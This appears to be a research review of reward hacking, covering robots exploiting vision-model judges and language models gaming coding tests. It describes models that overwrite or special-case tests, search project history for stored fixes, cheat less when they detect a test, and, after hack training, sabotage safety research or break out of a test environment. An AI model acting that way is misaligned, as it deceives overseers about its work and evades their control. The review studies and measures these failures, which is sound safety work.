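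Other systems use a visual model's score as the reward itself, which gives the policy thousands of episodes to find the model's mistakes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera frames whether a robot has succeeded. After about 5,000 episodes, the success rate had risen by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer had risen by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of the drawers raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

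The same thing happened on a real robot arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. That rate rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

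Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training with a KL penalty. In the ideal case, the probability of each outcome o changes according to

$$p_{\text{new}}(o) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(o)\,e^{\,r(o)/\beta}$$

where r is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to made-up scores with β = 0.5. The starting percentages are close to those in the experiment.

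| Outcome | Judge's score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 0.8 | 17% | 35% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 0.7 | 14% | 23% |
| Opens neither | 0.2 | 69% | 42% |

The judge gives a higher score to opening the right drawer, but both kinds of opening become more common because both score far above the usual failure. A designer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would conclude that training had gone well. To fix this, the team redrew the images with the other drawers in their original positions before scoring them. This raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix requires a record of where every object was, and it addresses only this kind of mistake.

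Other tests have found more complete failures:

- *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained only on a vision-language model's verdicts. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.
- *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as reward models mainly because policies learned to look successful. SOLE-R1 itself, a model trained for the job, more often failed by giving too weak a signal.
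- *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data. It gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer correctly.

A judge can also become less reliable even when the policy never trains on its verdicts. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a simulated arm's controller for placing a cube in a tray, using only successes the simulator had confirmed. A fixed vision-language model judged the attempts from a low front camera. In one kind of failure, the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor.

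Training raised the controller's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The share of hovering failures that the model wrongly accepted also rose, from 31.1% to 50.0%, because more of the remaining failures were low enough for the tray's rim to hide the gap. Undetected hovering still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, so the robot was much better overall. About half of the increase in the share of wrongly accepted failures also appeared when the team refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, so learning from successes explains only part of the increase.

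### Does a wider search reduce human error?

A wider search can correct mistakes in the reward code, such as the invalid rewards that many experts submitted in Booth and colleagues' study. A program that trained policies on hundreds of rewards in every grid layout, and scored each policy by how long the agent was not hungry, would have rejected any reward that taught the agent to stay at the water.

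Nothing in the same program would protect against a mistake in the score. The danger comes partly from chance, since picking the best of up to 400 rewards favours those that scored too high by luck. Eureka reduces this problem by training five new policies on the final reward. Repeating the training doesn't help when the mistake is consistent, as in HumanoidBench, where hopping backwards earns a high reward every time.

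A person doing the same search by hand would probably have noticed the problem, just as Rudin and colleagues noticed ANYmal dragging a leg. Automation removes that check unless the designer builds in a substitute. The Go1 that fell face-first at the starting line had been trained on a reward chosen only for its score in simulation.

It is less clear that a wider search widens the gap between the score and the designer's intent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that it will, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective, but the study didn't compare naturalness across searches of different sizes. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on two tasks, where success rose from 0.20 to 1.0 and alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 when they increased the candidates per round from one to eight. But their search selected for something close to alignment, and a similar model measured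 the result. The outcome seems to depend mostly on how much of the intent the score captures.

Automated search may also overfit a reward function to the training setup it uses. Eureka tested its final rewards with the same PPO settings it had used in the search, and BIRD used one learning algorithm per suite. Neither shows whether the selected rewards would still perform best with another algorithm.

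In BIRD, the best rewards moved no closer to the reference reward on most tasks over five rounds of search, as measured by EPIC, and closeness didn't predict performance. The search could have been overfitting the rewards to the learner, but this evidence is weak because Singh and colleagues showed that the best reward needn't resemble the task metric.

### How much a little human feedback helps

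Automated reward design can still involve people, and some of the strongest results come from systems that use a little of their time. Ma and colleagues also ran a version of Eureka in which a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in everyday language what to change. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one from the fully automatic search, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

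In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested automated reward design on a harder problem, the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They are not the team behind Eureka. Their only instruction to the system was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, the system trained agents on five of them, and GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs to pick the best. One of the researchers then wrote comments on that agent.

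The baseline was GT Sophy, an agent that raced at a superhuman level using a reward that experts had refined over a long period. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One trained agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
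| Five trained agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments with a model's worsened the results much more than training fewer agents did. With so few runs, the difference between eight and ten could easily be chance, but the difference between three and ten is unlikely to be. The team reports that without a person involved, performance tended to get worse from round to round.

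The person was useful even though GPT-4.1 was a fairly good judge. It agreed with people about which of two agents was better 74% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79%). Without the driving data, judging from video alone, it agreed with people only 63% of the time.

In *ENPIRE* (2026), people help during setup, working with coding agents to build an automatic test of success and a way to reset the robot. The agents then improve the robot's policy on real hardware. The paper describes the human work as a one-time effort, but Guan and colleagues' results suggest that people may need to recheck the test as the robot improves, because the remaining failures may be ones the test has not had to detect before.

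## Do language models exploit hand-written tests and checkers in the same way?

Developers often train language models to program by rewarding code that passes tests. This reward has few weights to balance and needs no physics simulator, so it largely avoids two of the main problems with robot rewards. Models still learn to pass tests without solving the problem, much as the Lego arm learned to raise the bottom of a brick without lifting it. Some models also change the tests themselves, whereas none of the simulated robots could change its reward function.

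### Why a test suite is a proxy

For each training problem, the model writes a batch of attempts. A program runs the tests on each attempt and rewards it based on the results, and the learning algorithm makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. For example, *From Rebound to Remedy* gives a reward of 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes every test. In mathematics, a checker compares the model's answer with a stored answer.

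Someone has to choose the tests for such a reward, and those tests cover only a few of the inputs a program might receive, even though the reward looks very close to the task metric. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The model could see two tests, for n = 3 and n = 7. The answer to both is 1, and one trained model submitted a program that always returns 1.

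A language model can pass visible tests by writing code that works only for the inputs they use. This is called special-casing, and hidden tests with other inputs usually expose it. A model that can edit the grader may instead change it so that any program passes. A model may also copy a solution it can access, such as one in a later version of the same project. The copied solution is correct, so it passes hidden tests too, and only a record of the model's actions can reveal the copying.

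In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined such records for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks whose answers a program can check. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They found some of the other answers by searching the internet for published solutions or reading files in the evaluation system. With stricter prompts, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under at least one of them.

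### Measuring the true reward separately

Most coding environments have no easy and exact way to distinguish a real solution from a fake one. Khalifa and colleagues built an environment that has one, based on an arithmetic game. For example, the model might have to combine 2, 3 and 4 to make 20, using each number once. It receives a file for its answer and a file containing the test, and returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the main training runs never use, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

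The team trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, two learned to hack and the other six improved at the game. The team then added a common step before reinforcement learning, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, here OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating.

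After imitating these solutions, some of the six models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its final attempts when it always chose its most likely output. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't hack, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The proportion of hacked examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the models that hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the larger set, which contained nearly 190 hacked examples. When the team trained it on a smaller set of 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were hacked, it hacked about 80% of the time. But the smaller set also gave the model less practice at solving puzzles without hacking, which may have contributed to the increase.

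The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Making the test file read-only would have stopped the first exploit but not the second.

### Penalties or cleaner training data?

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training to use the loophole and left that instruction out afterwards.

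| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | About 0.4 |
| Strict instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | Fell to 0 |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% once the instruction was removed | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for each detected hack | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing hacked examples before training | Near zero | About 0.78, the highest |

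With a penalty of p, a successful hack earns a reward of 1 − p. If the model solves a puzzle with probability q, an honest attempt earns q on average, so hacking earns more whenever q is below 1 − p. With a penalty of 0.25, hacking earns more on any puzzle the model solves less than 75% of the time, and a penalty of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%. This fits the team's finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking better. But on a puzzle the model never solves, a hack earns more than an honest failure even under the largest penalty they tested.

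The penalty doesn't require checking every answer. Hacks are unusually easy to detect in this environment, because a program can find every one by looking for changes to the files. Filtering the examples requires checking each one against the true reward, but only once. Filtering worked best here, though it can't help with models that discover the exploit on their own, as two of the eight did.

### Hacking that stops and starts again

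*From Rebound to Remedy* gives evidence that models return to hacking when honest solutions earn too little reward, and its training records also show the start of training. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, worked on LeetCode programming problems. They were allowed to rewrite the test function, but no prompt told them to do so.

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B both tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. After about ten steps they mostly tried to solve the problems, and after about 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that passed any program. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked the tests 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%.

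A simulated robot has to discover an exploit by moving at random. These models presumably find exploits more easily, because they were trained on text that includes a lot of code and many tests.

The learning algorithm helps explain why hard problems encourage hacking. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, and all of them compile. If one hack earns 3.5 and the 15 honest attempts earn 0.5, the hack's score is 3.9. If seven of the honest attempts also earn 3.5, the hack's score is only 1.0, and the algorithm reinforces those seven just as strongly as the hack.

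To reduce hacking, the researchers lowered the reward for attempts when the model's internal activity resembled its response to sentences about taking shortcuts. This cut hacking to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-4-mini then solved 12.0% of the test problems honestly, up from 1.2%. Training it without permission to change the tests worked better, raising that figure to 15.2%.

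### Predicting when hacking will take over

A model can start exploiting the same loophole early in one training run and late in another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with two Qwen3 models, of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could supply its own test function. In the others, it earned full reward for passing the examples in the problem statement. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

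A model that hacked more often before training didn't always reach this point sooner. Models tended to reach it sooner when they were allowed more attempts per problem. If 1% of attempts are hacks, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped together later in training, with fewer correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

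As in Booth and colleagues' grid world, the learning context matters, but here it affects when a flaw in the reward becomes apparent. A developer could see little hacking with one learning rate and wrongly conclude that the tests were sound.

The simulator, SimHack, predicts when hacking will begin without training the target model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. It draws a batch of attempts, then adjusts the probabilities using patterns learned from real runs. A hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others.

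The dataset contains 325 runs, but Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator for their main test to only ten runs of the smaller model. They then predicted the onset for the larger model in eight training set-ups and compared these predictions with estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

| Source of the prediction | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation with the real onsets |
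|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

In one set-up, with a low learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, apparently because hacking never reached 50% before training stopped. Without that set-up, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

The team also used the simulator to pick four orderings of the problems. With these orderings, real training ran 96.6% longer on average before hacking took over than it did with four baseline orderings. Two of the baselines put easy problems or the most hackable ones first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. The delay gives a developer more useful training, but it doesn't close the loophole.

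### Searching for a stored solution

The experiments so far gave models a loophole. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tried to remove every loophole to see whether models would look for one anyway. The study used 20 real tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large software projects. The models could read the code but not change it, had no internet access, and worked on copies of the projects without later history. Gui tested eight models from Chinese developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and ran each model three times on each task.

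Nearly all of the eight looked for a finished solution. They typically began by working on the problem, then searched the project's history for later changes, and sometimes searched the rest of the disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the original copy of the project might still contain the fix.

The models differed a good deal in how often they behaved suspiciously. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine of the last ten tasks and Kimi K2.7 on only one. Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8 on one task out of 20, a build problem where it was reasonable to inspect the installed packages. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, which were correcting an email address and adding a label for an image format.

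Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. The study doesn't test that explanation, and human programmers also look for an existing fix when they are stuck. Some of the flagged behaviour is also ambiguous. For example, the study puts listing the installed libraries in its most severe category, although programmers do this routinely. The study is stronger evidence that models search for existing fixes when a problem is hard than it is for any explanation of why.

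### Does a learned exploit carry over to new tasks?

To test whether their trained models would also cheat outside the task where they had learned to overwrite a test file, Khalifa and colleagues gave them ordinary Python problems from HumanEval, a standard collection. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the proportion that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder LeetCode problems, the highest rate was 14%.

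The models' usual exploit in the arithmetic game was to overwrite the test, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards, not just one technique.

The evidence for that conclusion has two weaknesses. The HumanEval prompt closely matched the training prompt, with the same two-file format and the same statement that only passing the test earns a reward. The rate is also a share of passing solutions, so it would rise if training on arithmetic had made the models worse at honest programming, even if they cheated no more often.

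Hacking learned in training can also carry over only to a limited extent. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could hack. They then tested it on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so passing requires cheating. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems, but only slightly on problems from real software projects. Training a model beforehand never to game evaluations didn't prevent it from learning to hack.

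#### From cheating on tests to other bad behaviour

In a late-2025 study from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained Claude models in coding environments with loopholes. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Broader bad behaviour that results from training on one narrow behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting prevented it most reliably.

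Jose and Stastny found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about the loopholes, then tested it in scenarios where it had an incentive to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The model became more misaligned only in the runs where it learned to hack. Inoculation prompting again kept misalignment low, although Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in another replication.

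They also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model expressed that view when asked but became even more misaligned after learning to hack.

In both studies, researchers set out to produce hacking, but Anthropic has since described faults in its ordinary training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a review that spring, staff flagged over 10% of the company's production training environments for problems including hackable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

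Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that training on many hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much harm the occasional undetected loophole does.

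### Exploits that spread and policies that fail to transfer

An exploit for one grader can fail outside training, just as the Go1's dragging gait failed on a real track. If a model has learned only to overwrite a test file, the exploit won't work where the model can't modify that file.

A model that has learned to look for weaknesses in any grader can find a different exploit in a new environment and may keep earning a high reward while failing at the real task. A second simulator can often expose a policy that overfits the first, but a cheating model may also score highly on a second test suite that has its own loopholes. To detect this, the developer needs hidden tests or a record of how the model got its result.

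Variety in training may therefore affect robots and language models differently. Domain randomization makes a robot less reliant on any one simulator's errors, but training a language model in many hackable environments could teach it that looking for exploits generally increases reward, as Anthropic's 80-environment experiment suggests.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on fictional documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the developer preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then measured how far each copy's code followed the grader's preference.

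The effect of the grader's preference tended to grow during training in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. It was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that another group had trained to hack. The effect changed far less in a similarly trained Kimi K2.5, so learning to hack doesn't always make a model this sensitive to its grader.

### How often do current models cheat?

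Published cheating rates vary so much because some tests use problems that a model can pass only by cheating, while others use tasks that it could complete honestly.

| Test | Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% (37.5% with an instruction not to hack) |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% (20.0% with the instruction) |
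| A benchmark of tempting tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% |
| A benchmark of tempting tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 10% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

The figures for impossible problems come from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The Gray Swan figures are from December and appear in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The Gray Swan test uses 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, and defines cheating broadly. In one example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

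A low cheating rate may partly mean that a model recognises it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), who ran the benchmark of tempting tasks, added a sentence to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed grader, so its 10% average may understate how often it cheats in normal use.
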